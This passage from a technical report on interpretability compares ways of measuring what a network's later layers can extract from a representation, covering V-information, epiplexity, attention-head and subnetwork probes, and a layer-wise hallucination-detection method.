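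A sender who knows the key can transmit a short decryption program and the 128-bit key, after which the labels require no more bits. With the online code, the receiver has to discover the key from examples. If the cipher is secure, no feasible learner can do this, and each label still takes about 1 bit. The V-information for the family of all fast programs is the full 1 bit, because one of those programs has the right key built in.

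A readout can be easy to run and short to describe but practically impossible to find. V-information reflects only whether the family contains the readout. When a code sends the model explicitly, the total code length includes the model's description. The online code's length instead increases with the number of examples needed to learn the readout.

### Epiplexity

In the paper that introduced epiplexity in January 2026, Finzi and colleagues separate the cost of the model from the cost of the data for an observer with limited computing time. Let X be a dataset and T a limit on running time. Among all programs P that can assign a probability to X and generate samples within that limit, let P* be the one that minimises

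|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, the structure that the observer can extract. The second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this observer.

A simple repeating pattern has low entropy and low epiplexity. For 1,000 random bits, the best program is a short one that treats every string as equally likely, so the entropy is about 1,000 bits and the epiplexity is close to zero. Finzi and colleagues prove nearly the same result for the output of a pseudorandom generator. They also prove that some data have high epiplexity, but only by assuming that one-way functions exist, and the amount they prove grows only with the logarithm of the data's length.

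Their experiments suggest much larger differences. They used cellular automata, rows of binary cells that all update by one fixed rule, and trained language models to predict the state of a row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly, so the entropy and the epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the entropy was high and the epiplexity low. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more of the structure, and the epiplexity was high.

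With more computing power, a model usually finds more structure, but it can also find that the structure is simple. When a model for rule 54 had enough computing power to work through the intermediate steps, its epiplexity suddenly dropped, probably because it had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. Models with less computing power had to learn a larger collection of shortcuts.

The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area under a model's loss curve and above its final loss. For the two layers in the invented example, this area is again 240 and 560 bits. Finzi and colleagues note that this estimate subtracts one upper bound from another, so it is not a reliable bound, and that a program of this length is not guaranteed to run within the time limit. Their more rigorous method trains a student model on samples from a teacher model and adds up the divergence between the two at each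 step. It takes two to ten times as long and usually gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

Finzi and colleagues also define a conditional version of epiplexity for predicting one variable from another, which a researcher could apply to labels and representations. A low value would then be desirable, because it would mean that a short program is enough to read the label from the representation. Finzi and colleagues look for high values because they want training data from which a model learns as much reusable structure as possible. In one test, they trained models on chess games with the final position written before the moves. This order had higher epiplexity than the usual one, and the resulting models were better at judging which side was ahead. They warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that a model has learned anything useful for a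 particular task.

They say that V-entropy limits only the time it takes to run a model, whereas their measure sets one limit for training and running together. Their estimates do include the computation spent on training, but the formal definition doesn't count the time spent searching for the best program. In the encryption example, a program with the key built in is short and fast, so both the epiplexity and the entropy of the labels given the representations would be low, even though no learner could find that program. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) makes a related criticism, that epiplexity measures the structure available in principle and leaves out what it takes to learn it.

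Others have adapted epiplexity. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) use the word for two quantities: the mutual information between an agent's state and the hidden structure of its environment, and a description length like that of Finzi and colleagues, reported when the hidden structure isn't accessible. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) studies Zhang and Levin's differentiable approximation, which a network could be trained to increase. If the total variance is fixed, the approximation is higher for representations that spread the variance evenly over many directions. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to markets and points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the observer has the simulator's code.

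### What a trained network has already paid for

The later layers of a trained network have fixed weights, so they apply a readout without having to learn one. Their output doesn't depend on how many examples it took to find that readout. V-information with a suitable family is therefore the better measure of what the later layers can extract now, because a codelength also counts the effort of learning the readout, which the network already did during training.

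How hard a readout is to find still affects whether the network has it. The later layers also had to learn from finite data by gradient descent, so they are unlikely to contain a readout like the decryption program, even if their architecture could express it. If we used a family that includes every function the architecture can compute, we would credit the network with readouts that no realistic training could have found.

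The codelength of a new probe is a poor estimate of how hard it was for the network to learn a readout. ELMo was trained on 5.5 billion words, while Voita and Titov's probe had fewer than a million labels. ELMo was trained to predict words rather than parts of speech, so its training may not have favored a readout that a probe finds easily. Its layers also adapted to each other during training, whereas a probe is trained from scratch on a finished representation. A readout could therefore be hard for the probe to learn but have developed easily within the network.

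The prior in the variational code could account for what the network's later layers already compute. If the probe had the same architecture as those layers and its prior were concentrated on their trained weights, a readout that the network already performs would add almost nothing to the codelength, and other readouts would add more the further the weights had to move from their trained values. The codelength would then measure how much the network would have to change to use the property. Finzi and colleagues allow for something similar by defining epiplexity relative to a given model, but they leave its use with pretrained networks to future work.

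## How can the observer be limited to what the later layers compute?

In 2022, Pimentel and colleagues proposed that to find out how much information a component could use from the representation it reads, a researcher should train a probe with that component's architecture. They call this the architectural bottleneck principle, because the architecture limits what the component could get out of its input, whatever its weights.

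Pimentel and colleagues applied this idea to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that have access to several words at once. An attention head multiplies one token's vector by a matrix K and another's by a matrix Q. The dot product of the results is the pair's score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Their probe performs the same operations with new matrices of the same size, trained so that the weights pick out the grammatical links between words. Its predictive family contains every prediction that some choice of K and Q can produce.

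Under this principle, different components need different probes. The last layer of most classifiers is a matrix followed by softmax, so its probe should be linear, as Alain and Bengio proposed. They also used linear probes for earlier layers, which the principle doesn't support because the next component there has a different form. If a component is expressive enough to produce the true probability of every label for every vector, its V-information equals the mutual information. The principle then leads to the same choice as the rule that a probe should be as powerful as possible.

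Pimentel and colleagues add that matching the architecture controls how easy extraction is, because it restricts the probe's capacity. But even a small architecture can implement a readout that no learner could find, such as the decryption program with the key built in.

The principle specifies what kind of operations the probe should use, but not whether the probe should also have the component's trained weights, or how much of the network counts as one component. An earlier definition is also ambiguous about the weights. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, call information usable if later layers can easily extract it. They treat this as equivalent to being decodable by a separate network with the same kinds of operation, and they measure usable information as the label's entropy minus the log loss of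 a small trained network. But a separate network learns its own weights, so it may learn a readout that the later layers lack.

### Three families with the same head

A downstream family is a predictive family built from the operations that the later layers compute. Let L be the next k transformer blocks after the probed representation. Every function in the family runs L and then applies a head, which is a small trained map from the output of L to a prediction of the property:

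head(z) = softmax(W · Norm(z) + b)

The head normalises its input because the components that read the running state in a Llama-style transformer do so too. The matrix W and the constant vector b are always trainable. Three versions of the family differ in the weights of L:

| Family | Weights of the later layers | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | exactly as trained | W and b |
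| Masked | as trained, with any selection set to zero | W, b and the selection |
| Free | any values | W, b and all the weights of L |

The observer takes the same input as L, which in a transformer means the vectors of all the tokens. The probe built like an attention head is a free family for a single component.

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) introduced masks as a way of probing. Cao and colleagues look for a smaller network, inside the trained one, that already performs the task. Gradient descent cannot train a mask that is either 0 or 1, so they use random masks that can take any value from 0 to 1 but often land exactly on 0 or 1. They penalize every nonzero mask to encourage training to remove weights. They mask the whole encoder, including the layers that produce the representation, whereas a downstream family has to leave those layers unchanged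 and mask only the later ones.

Masks can also be coarse or fine. Cao and colleagues mask 72 weight matrices in BERT. Using one mask per matrix allows 2⁷² possible selections, while using one per weight means tens of millions of masks. Every coarse selection is also a possible fine selection, so finer masks bring the family closer to the free version.

The two-bit problem shows how the three families can differ. The state contains a and b, and the property is whether they differ. Suppose one group of units in the next block writes the size of a + b into a spare entry, and another group subtracts it. With frozen weights, the spare entry is always zero and the head gets 0 bits. A mask that removes the second group leaves the size of a + b in the spare entry, and the head gets the full bit. If instead every unit in the block depends on only one of the two bits, no mask can combine them, but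 free weights still can.

In general, V-information cannot fall from the frozen to the masked to the free family. A mask that keeps every weight leaves the later layers as trained, so the masked family contains the frozen one. Every masked network is one setting of the free weights, so the free family contains the masked one. All three can match the label frequencies, because the head includes the constant b. Under that condition a larger family never has less V-information, and the mutual information is the upper limit:

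0 ≤ I_frozen ≤ I_masked ≤ I_free ≤ I(R;Y)

Estimates can break this order, because training may not find the best mask or the best free weights. The frozen version is less prone to this problem because only W and b change, which makes its log loss convex, as it is for a linear probe. Pimentel and colleagues divide V-information by mutual information and call the result the V-coefficient. In these families it lies between 0 and 1 whenever the mutual information isn't zero.

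The frozen version also reduces to something familiar. Since L is then a fixed function, head(L(r)) is simply the head applied to the state k blocks later:

I_frozen(R at layer ℓ → Y) = I_head(R at layer ℓ + k → Y)

A researcher can therefore compute the frozen score without a special probe, by running the network as usual, saving the states k blocks later and training the head on them.

### Why the frozen layers need a trained head

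Taking the prediction from the network's own output, without a head, breaks optional ignorance, though it may seem more faithful to the network. For example, a researcher could compare the probabilities that a language model gives to "is" and "are" as the next word to find out whether a sentence has a singular or plural subject. The family then contains a single function, which cannot ignore its input, so its score can be negative.

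Suppose singular and plural subjects are equally common, and the model always gives one of the two verbs a probability of 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent. The correct verb gets the higher probability for 60 per cent of the subjects of each kind. The model's average loss is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 3.32 = 1.42 bits. If the model gives each verb 50 per cent without the representation, its loss in that case is 1 bit, and the score is 1 − 1.42 = −0.42 bits.

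The model's output contains some information about the subject, but the forecasts are far too confident. A head with one weight and one constant can correct this by multiplying the log-odds by 0.18, which turns a 90 per cent forecast into 60 per cent. The loss is then 0.971 bits and the score is 0.029 bits. If the output contained no information, the head could set the weight to zero and score zero.

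### When a linear probe overstates what the next reader can use

A linear probe extracts no information from the two bits, although a small nonlinear component could extract all of it. Normalisation can produce the opposite error. Suppose a layer's state always points in a fixed direction u, its length t is 1 for one label and 2 for the other, and the labels are equally common. In two dimensions, with u = (1, 0), the state is either (1, 0) or (2, 0).

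A linear probe can use the score z = s(t − 1.5). Its loss is log₂(1 + e^(−s/2)), which approaches zero as s grows, so a linear observer has 1 bit of V-information. The head defined above first normalises the state, which turns both states into (1.41, 0). It therefore makes the same forecast for both, and its V-information is zero.

Now let the head read the state after the attention step in the next block. The attention step also normalises its input. If the other tokens are the same in both cases, it receives identical vectors and returns the same output c. The transformer then adds c to the original state, which gives tu + c. If c points away from u, the longer state ends up closer to the direction of u than the shorter one does. Normalisation keeps this difference in direction, and the head can read the label from it:

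| Observer | State for t = 1 | State for t = 2 | V-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 bit |
| Normalisation and linear head | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) | 0 bits |
| The same, after adding c = (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.26, 0.63) | 1 bit |
| The same, after adding c = (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) | 0 bits |

The last row shows that c must usually point along a different line from u. The exception is a c that points directly opposite to u and is longer than one state but shorter than the other, because it reverses only the shorter state.

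The full bit that the linear probe recovers is therefore more than the first normalised reader can use, though one more step of the network may make the bit available. If every later step adds only vectors along u, or nothing, the bit never becomes available. For brains, Baker and colleagues write that a linear decoder may be too restrictive, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, or not restrictive enough, because neurons are sparsely connected and cannot combine every signal that the decoder can.

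The length example also shows why the trainable part belongs after the later layers. Almudévar and Ortega build their family by putting a trainable map, the stitcher, in front of fixed later layers, which suits their purpose of comparing two networks. But a stitcher that could add a constant vector could supply c itself, and the observer would get the full bit even if no step of the network added anything useful. Putting the map in front therefore measures what the later layers could use once the map has translated their input.

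### How many layers should the observer include?

The answer in the length example changed when the observer gained half a block, and real results can change too. Hewitt and colleagues' linear probes of RoBERTa could extract more information about sentiment from layer 7 than from layer 12. If an observer at layer 7 instead runs the next five frozen layers and then applies the same kind of probe, it gets the layer 12 score, which is 0.121 bits lower.

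If L contains all the remaining blocks, the frozen score at every layer equals the last layer's score, so a graph of it against depth is as flat as a graph of mutual information and can fail to show information that the later layers need. Kleinman and colleagues, for example, trained networks on a task from neuroscience in which the input gives the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of a left and a right target. The network has to choose the target that matches the dominant colour. Because the target colours are random, the correct direction is independent of the dominant colour, but the network needs that colour to find it.

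After training, usable information about the colour fell from layer to layer. In a small network with five layers, the last layer had approximately zero bits about colour and the full bit about direction. An observer with all the frozen later layers would therefore find almost no information about colour at any layer, including the layers from which the network computed the direction. A researcher could find the colour information by attaching the head one or two layers later.

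One could instead let the observer attach its head at a given layer or any later one, and take the best result as that layer's frozen score. This score can never rise with depth, because the observer has fewer layers left to choose from. This restores the pattern that the data processing inequality gives for mutual information. For RoBERTa, every layer up to the seventh would score at least as well on sentiment as a linear probe does at layer 7. But under this definition, the embedding layer also encodes whatever the network will later make readable, even though the network has not yet computed any of it.

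As L grows, the V-information of a free family can only stay the same or rise, unlike that of a frozen family. The same is true of a masked family if its masks cover the constants as well as the matrices. A block passes the state through unchanged if the last matrices of its attention and MLP steps are zero, along with any constants that follow them. Free weights and such masks can both produce these zeros, so each longer family contains the shorter ones.

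What "readable by the later layers" means therefore depends on the number of blocks, k. With k = 0, the output head must be able to read the property directly. A large k includes information that the network still has to compute, and can exclude information that the network uses in those blocks but does not keep. Pimentel and colleagues' principle suggests an observer the size of one component, but a component could be an attention head, an attention step or a whole block. The definition of V-information doesn't favour any of these, so a researcher should report the score for several values of k.

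### The head and its labels

Even with frozen layers, the head is still trained on labels that may not have been used to train the network. A head that maps BERT's 768 numbers to 17 parts of speech has 13,056 weights and 17 constants. A frozen downstream observer could therefore memorise random tags, as Hewitt and Liang's linear probe did, if word identity is still easy to read after L.

The head could take the vocabulary scores as its input, to stay closer to the network's own output, but this would not restrict it. Let U be the matrix that turns the last normalised state into a score for every token. U has tens of thousands of rows and far fewer columns. If its columns are linearly independent, a linear head on the scores can undo U and then apply any W, so it can make exactly the same forecasts as a linear head on the state.

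V-information also sets no limit on the size of W. In practice, normalisation adds a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. The two states in the length example would therefore differ very slightly even without c, and a head with enormous weights could amplify the difference into a full bit. The zero in the table holds for exact normalisation. A researcher using real software has to limit the size of the weights or the numerical precision to get a result close to zero.

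The frozen layers may also help the head for reasons unrelated to what they learned. In Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network, the first rectified layer helped the linear probes most. A researcher can check for this by replacing the weights of L with random ones and retraining the head. If the score is as high as before, the property is readable, but the training of the later layers did not make it so.

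### Other tokens can supply the answer

A linear probe usually receives the vector of one token. A downstream observer that includes attention receives the vectors of all the tokens, so it is harder to tell which vector contained the information. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the vector for "love" in "they love music" encodes that the word is a verb. The observer could compute this from the vectors for "they" and "music", even if the vector for "love" contained no information.

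For this reason, *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026), a study of how to audit benchmarks, allows readouts to use only the representation. In its example, a representation contains only M², the square of a number M. No readout can recover the sign of M from M². But if the readout could get the sign from somewhere else, it would recover M exactly, and one might wrongly conclude that the representation had been enough.

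One answer is to make claims only about whole layers, using all the tokens' vectors as the representation. To make a claim about one token, a researcher can use the idea of conditional probing and treat the other tokens as the baseline. The simplest way is to run the later layers once with all the vectors and once with that token's vector replaced by a constant. But the difference between the two scores could be negative, because frozen attention can't be adjusted to ignore the vector.

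We can solve this problem by giving the head both outputs. Let z be the output of L with all the vectors, and z₀ its output when the constant replaces one token's vector. As in conditional probing, one head receives z₀ and a block of zeros, and the other receives z₀ and z. The difference between their lowest losses is the conditional V-information that the token's vector adds, and it cannot be negative.

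This only partly solves the problem. If two tokens both store the answer, each adds zero bits once the observer has the other, even though together they may provide a full bit. The constant vector may also be unlike anything the frozen layers received in training. Their output z₀ could then be worse than the other tokens alone would allow, which would make the token under study look more informative than it is.

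The researcher also has to choose the token at which to attach the head. In a left-to-right language model, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so a head attached to the third token can't use the fifth token's vector. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about brains, where an area can't use a signal that cannot reach it.

### Free layers bring back the objection to strong probes

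A single attention head with free weights is a narrow observer. A long stack of free blocks can read almost anything. The example of four nouns and four verbs with the numbers 1 to 8 in random order shows why. Three rectified units can detect whether x is a particular whole number n:

max(0, x − n + 1) − 2 max(0, x − n) + max(0, x − n − 1)

This is 1 when x = n and 0 for every other whole number. Four such detectors, one for each noun, add up to 1 for a noun and 0 for a verb. They amount to a lookup table and take only 12 hidden units. If each block's MLP has 3,072 hidden units, four times the size of a 768-number state, it has room for 1,024 entries.

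Real states are long vectors, but projecting finitely many different vectors onto a random direction almost surely gives each one a different number. Narrower detectors can then distinguish these numbers. The normalisation before each MLP complicates this, though a large constant entry in the state would keep the scale nearly the same for every input. With enough free blocks, the observer can therefore recover any labelling of a finite set of distinct states.

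A transformer almost surely gives different prompts different states. For any finite set of prompts, the V-information of a deep enough free family therefore approaches the mutual information, so it is nearly the same at every layer.

A probe would have to see an example of every entry to learn such a table, so its measured score on new texts would be lower. Even so, free layers can learn a great deal on their own. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT's weights to parse sentences and scored 89.9 per cent for correctly labelled grammatical links. When they first reset every weight to a random value, fine-tuning still reached 74.5 per cent, so most of the score didn't depend on anything BERT had learned before. A probe with one hidden layer reached only 42.8 per cent on a similarly randomised network. Fine-tuning also changes the layers below the representation, so free later layers alone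 would probably do somewhat worse than 74.5 per cent.

The old objection to strong probes, that they can learn the task themselves, therefore also applies to free downstream families, and it becomes more serious with every added block. Giving the observer the same architecture as the rest of the network does not rule out this problem, because such an architecture is good at learning new tasks.

### A criterion for genuine encoding

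Let V be a downstream family with k blocks, and let B be a baseline, which may be empty. A representation R encodes a property Y for its later layers if

I_V(R→Y | B) > τ

where τ is a threshold of zero or more that the researcher sets in advance. The encoding is genuine if the condition holds with frozen weights. If it holds only with masks, the network contains suitable parts, but other weights interfere with them. If it holds only with free weights, the architecture could extract the property, but these later layers don't make it readable to the head.

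If two networks differ only in their weights after layer 8, the free family gives layer 8 the same score in both, because it ignores the later layers' trained weights. The frozen family can give different scores. So only frozen and masked families can measure whether a particular network's later layers can use the information.

Retraining the later layers can therefore change whether layer 8 genuinely encodes a property, even if layer 8's vectors stay exactly the same. Some researchers may see this as a fault because they think of encoding as a fact about the vectors alone. But every measure of usable information depends on an observer. This is just harder to notice with a linear probe, because the observer is the same for every network.

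The criterion combines V-information from Xu and colleagues, the baseline from Hewitt and colleagues, the matching of probe to component from Pimentel and colleagues, and the masks from Cao and colleagues. The criterion itself, the ordering of the three families, the identity for frozen layers, the length example and the two-output head for single tokens are derived from these papers' definitions rather than taken from them. No experiment described so far tests the criterion as a whole.

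Su and Zhang's definition of decodability is close to what this report calls encoding. They say that a family of readouts decodes M from a representation if some readout in the family has an expected loss below a tolerance ε. Decodability therefore depends on the representation, the family and the tolerance. They use the word "encoding" only for positive mutual information, which involves no readout.

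Their definition compares the loss with a fixed tolerance, not with the loss the observer could achieve without the representation. Suppose a property is rare and only one word in a hundred has it. An observer who always forecasts 1 per cent has a loss of 0.081 bits. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the property would count as decodable from any representation, even one that was always zero. V-information avoids this by subtracting the loss from the V-entropy.

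The result also depends on the choice of loss. Su and Zhang use squared error for a number M, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the representation is M², the best guess for M is zero, with an average error of 1, the same as without the representation. An observer who forecasts probabilities can do much better by splitting the probability between the two numbers whose square is M².

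*Readout Representation* (2025) proposes a definition for single vectors. A vector represents a signal if a chosen readout method returns that signal from it, whatever caused the vector. Misrepresentation is then easy to define as the readout returning something other than the true signal. The criterion above can't identify individual misrepresentations because it averages over many inputs, though the same observer's pointwise scores could. But a definition based on one readout doesn't compare the result with a baseline or specify where the readout comes from.

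Pimentel and colleagues stress that the information a component could extract is only an upper limit on what it does extract. Freezing the weights reduces this difference because the observer has to use the computation that the network actually performs, but it doesn't eliminate the difference because the head is still added to the network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the same distinction between all the information that someone could decode and the part that downstream computations use. A property can satisfy the criterion with frozen weights at every depth and still have no effect on the network's output.

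## What have probes built from the network's own parts found?

Several experiments have used probes built from parts of the network under study, such as an attention head, the trained weights or the output matrix. Some train the probe's weights, some mask them and some freeze them. But the experiments cover different models and properties, and only some measure information in bits.

### How much grammar could an attention head read?

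Pimentel and colleagues tested the architectural bottleneck principle on whole dependency trees. In such a tree, every word has one parent. The parent is the word it depends on or, for the main word of the sentence, an artificial root. An attention head also links words, because softmax gives each word a set of weights that add up to 1. The attentional probe treats a word's weights as scores for its possible parents, and turns them into a probability for a whole tree in three steps:

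1. Multiply the weights of all the links in the tree.
2. Do the same for every other tree the sentence could have.
3. Divide the first product by the sum of all the products.

If w_ij is the weight of word j as the parent of word i, this gives

q(tree | R) = Π w_ij / Σ Π w_ij

where each product runs over the links of one tree and the sum runs over all trees.

Suppose that in the sentence "Dogs bark", the probe gives "dogs" a weight of 0.7 for attaching to "bark" and 0.2 for attaching to the root, and gives "bark" a weight of 0.8 for attaching to the root and 0.1 for attaching to "dogs". The correct tree has "bark" as the main word and scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The only other tree has "dogs" as the main word and scores 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The correct tree therefore gets a probability of 0.56/0.58, or 97 per cent, and the log loss is 0.05 bits.

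The English sentences in the experiment averaged 15 words, and a sentence of that length has 15¹⁴ possible trees, or about 29 quadrillion. Adding up their scores one by one would be impractical, but the matrix–tree theorem gives the same sum as the determinant of a 15-by-15 matrix, which a computer can find almost instantly.

The probe's matrices K and Q each turn a word's vector into 64 numbers, as BERT's own attention heads do. For the case without the representation, Pimentel and colleagues replaced each word's vector with a trained vector for its position, so the input reveals the sentence's length but not its words. An attention head given the real vectors can match the predictions made from positions alone only if it can recover the positions from those vectors, so the family may not strictly satisfy optional ignorance.

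For English, the probe extracted the most information from these layers:

| Model | Layer | Bits extracted | Share of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (multilingual) | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |

The estimated total, 31.2 bits per sentence, comes from a much more flexible parser, the best of 50 that Pimentel and colleagues trained with different settings. If that parser missed some of the information, the true total is higher and the shares in the table are too large.

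The same probe did not find most of the tree in an untrained network with BERT's design. Random weights normally lose no information about the sentence, so the difference must come from how easily an attention head can read the vectors. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, a large MLP probe predicted part of speech almost as well from an untrained network as from a trained one. Part of speech is an easier property, so the comparison isn't exact, but a single free attention head seems limited enough to largely avoid the old objection that a strong probe can learn the task itself. The attention-head probe's results in Basque, Tamil and Turkish were similar to those in English.

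Pimentel and colleagues also tried a more restricted probe, in which K and Q are the same matrix. It resembles earlier "structural" probes, which looked for trees in the distances between word vectors. With one matrix, the score for "bark" as the parent of "dogs" equals the score for "dogs" as the parent of "bark", so the probe has to find the direction of a link in some other way. The best result for English was 23 bits. Real attention heads have separate matrices, so the missing 5 bits reflect a restriction on the probe that the network doesn't have.

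They stop at one attention head because the score of a much larger probe would probably reflect the training run more than the architecture. A probe's measured loss is the sum of four parts: the uncertainty that remains for an unlimited observer, the loss due to the limits of the probe family, the loss due to imperfect training, and sampling error. Training usually works well in a small family, so the score mostly reflects the family's limits. In a family as large as the whole of BERT, those limits would add little to the loss, and imperfect training would probably add more.

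### Do BERT's own heads compute these trees?

The attentional probe has free weights, so its 28 bits measure how much a head of this kind could read. To see what the existing heads do, Pimentel and colleagues took the attention weights that BERT computes with its trained matrices, put them directly into the formula for trees, and counted how many words received the correct parent. No head's weights closely resembled a dependency tree in any of the four languages.

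For attention weights, the free version succeeds and the frozen one fails. But this frozen test is stricter than the frozen family defined earlier, because it has no trained head to translate the result and considers only one attention head at a time. Pimentel and colleagues point out that BERT may spread grammatical information over several attention heads. An observer that read the state after the attention step would receive the output of all the heads and might recover much more of the tree. The frozen result is also a percentage of correct parents, so it cannot be subtracted from 28.0 bits to find how much of the available information BERT's heads do not extract.

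### Masking weights instead of adding them

Cao and colleagues used masks to search for a subnetwork of BERT that performs a task. They compared this method with a one-hidden-layer MLP probe that reads BERT's unmasked output. Both methods end in the same kind of trained head. By default, each mask covers one neuron's weights in one of BERT's 72 matrices, for a total of 55,296 masks.

They repeated the test on two versions of BERT, one with random weights everywhere except in its word embeddings and one with random weights throughout. The scores are percentages: accuracy for part of speech, correctly labelled links for parsing, and F1, which penalises both missed and false names, for named entities.

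| Property | Probe | Pretrained | Embeddings kept | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Part of speech | MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Dependency parsing | Subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Dependency parsing | MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Named entities | MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

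On the pretrained model, the subnetwork scores higher in every comparison, and for parsing it leads by 10 points. BERT therefore contains parts that parse much better than a new MLP does on top of its output. But for part of speech, the subnetwork still scores 87.53 per cent when only the embeddings are left, barely above the 86 per cent that a lookup table achieves in English. The embeddings therefore probably account for most of the subnetwork's accuracy on this task, and a high part-of-speech score from a masked network is weak evidence that the layers above the embeddings are responsible for it.

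Cao and colleagues write that their subnetwork probe scores much lower than the MLP on the random models for parsing and named entities. Their figures clearly support this only for named entities with all weights random. For parsing with the embeddings kept, the two probes are level. The stronger evidence for masks is the drop in score from the pretrained model to the one with only its embeddings. For parsing, that drop is 33 points with the subnetwork and 23 with the MLP.

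They also compared the probes at equal complexity, measured by the number of bits needed to send the probe's parameters. For the MLP, they counted each parameter as either 1 or 32 bits, since the right precision is debatable. Each mask takes one bit, so a subnetwork with one mask for each of the 72 matrices needs only 72 bits. At that size it still did well on part-of-speech tagging and parsing, while the MLP's scores fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. Even at 1 bit per parameter, which favors the MLP, the subnetwork was more accurate at every level of complexity.

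The 72-bit figure is so low because it is calculated for a receiver that already has BERT. It also leaves out the weights of the trained head. Both probes need a head, so this doesn't favour either of them, but it means that 72 bits doesn't cover all the information needed to find parts of speech in BERT.

The masks also showed where BERT's useful weights lie. When Cao and colleagues removed as many weights as they could while keeping the score within 10 per cent of fine-tuning, the weights left for part of speech were mostly in lower layers, those for parsing were higher, and those for named entities were higher still. In the network with random layers, the remaining weights were spread evenly, as one would expect if masking were building a solution from random weights. The clustering in pretrained BERT therefore suggests that training had put the relevant operations in particular layers.

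These results don't show what the layers after a given point can extract from the representation there, because the masks cover the whole encoder and so also change that representation.

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small transformer from scratch, with three encoder and three decoder layers, and applied subnetwork probing to it. In its training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects. In the test sentences, such phrases modified indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The full network translated 47.0 per cent of these into Japanese correctly, and a subnetwork translated 91.4 per cent correctly. When the task was to write the sentence's meaning as a logical formula, the scores were 55.3 and 91.2 per cent.

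This looks like the masked case in the criterion for genuine encoding, where the network has suitable parts but other weights interfere with them. Some of the improvement may be new learning, though, because Kumon and Yanaka trained the masks on other examples of the new kind of sentence. Masking a random network of the same size in the same way would help show how much. For phrases that modify the subject, the full network failed almost completely. Masks raised translation accuracy to 57.0 per cent, with large differences between training runs, but raised accuracy on the logical formulas to only 12.4 per cent.

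### Usable information during training

The information that later layers could read also changes as a network learns. Kleinman and colleagues tracked it with a small separate decoder, trained on the network's representations at successive stages of learning. In one experiment, they trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten numbered classes. The network had to report only whether the class number was even or odd, which takes 1 bit. The full class label has 3.32 bits, so a network that kept only what the task required would hold just 1 bit about the label.

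Usable information about the full label in the last layer first rose well above that level, although the network wasn't trained to predict the full label. It began to fall around the hundredth pass through the data, and by the end only the even-or-odd bit remained. Accuracy on new images rose during training.

The result bears on a controversy about whether networks compress their input during training. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that networks first fit the data and then discard irrelevant information. Saxe and colleagues argued in 2018 that the second phase depended on the network's activation function and on how mutual information was estimated. Usable information can fall in a deterministic network even when mutual information stays the same, so Kleinman and colleagues could observe a discarding phase without relying on those estimates.

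The fall in usable information occurred with batches of 128 images or fewer but not with 256 or more, and with initial learning rates of 0.05 and above but not with 0.01. The same settings produced no visible rise and fall on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups. Networks trained first to name the dominant colour in the checkerboard task, and then to name the direction, kept usable information about colour in their last layer, though the new task didn't require it. The usable information in a layer therefore depends partly on how the network was trained, even when the final task is the same.

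Although Kleinman and colleagues define usable information by what later layers can extract, their decoder doesn't match those layers. Their small checkerboard network has layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units, while the decoder has layers of 128, 64 and 32. In ResNet-18, only a linear classifier follows the last layer, but the decoder there has two hidden layers. A high score may therefore overstate what the network could extract. A low score is more convincing, unless the decoder trained badly, because if a larger decoder extracts almost nothing, the network's next step is unlikely to extract more. In a very few cases the decoder overfitted so much that the estimate was negative, and Kleinman and colleagues set those values to zero.

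### Reading every layer through the output head

A language model already has a readout for one property, the next token. Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, used this readout at every layer without training anything. They took the state at layer ℓ, skipped the remaining layers and sent it straight through the model's output head, its own trained map from states to token probabilities. They did this for the tokens of a question, once with a background text in front of it and once without. The difference in average log loss is the layer's usable information, and the final score adds up all layers:

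I_ℓ = (loss at layer ℓ without the text) − (loss at layer ℓ with the text)

LI = Σ I_ℓ

Kim and colleagues wanted to detect questions that the text doesn't answer, since models often make up answers to them. They tested versions of Llama 3 and Phi-3 with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. As with the probes of RoBERTa, usable information rose and fell across the layers. Some middle layers separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, but later layers often lost or distorted that information.

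The summed score was higher when the model was right. After the prompt "Are you certain about the answer?", it averaged 0.47 for correct answers to answerable questions and 0.51 when the model correctly declined to answer. The averages for wrong answers were 0.02 and −0.06. These figures come from only 100 examples.

Other results are harder to interpret. With the prompt "Is this question answerable?", the average score was nearly the same for answerable questions (0.322) and unanswerable ones (0.321). The prompt "Do you like your answer?" produced the widest gap in that comparison, with averages of 0.161 and −0.023. If the score measured how much the text helps with the question, the prompt about answerability should have produced the wider gap.

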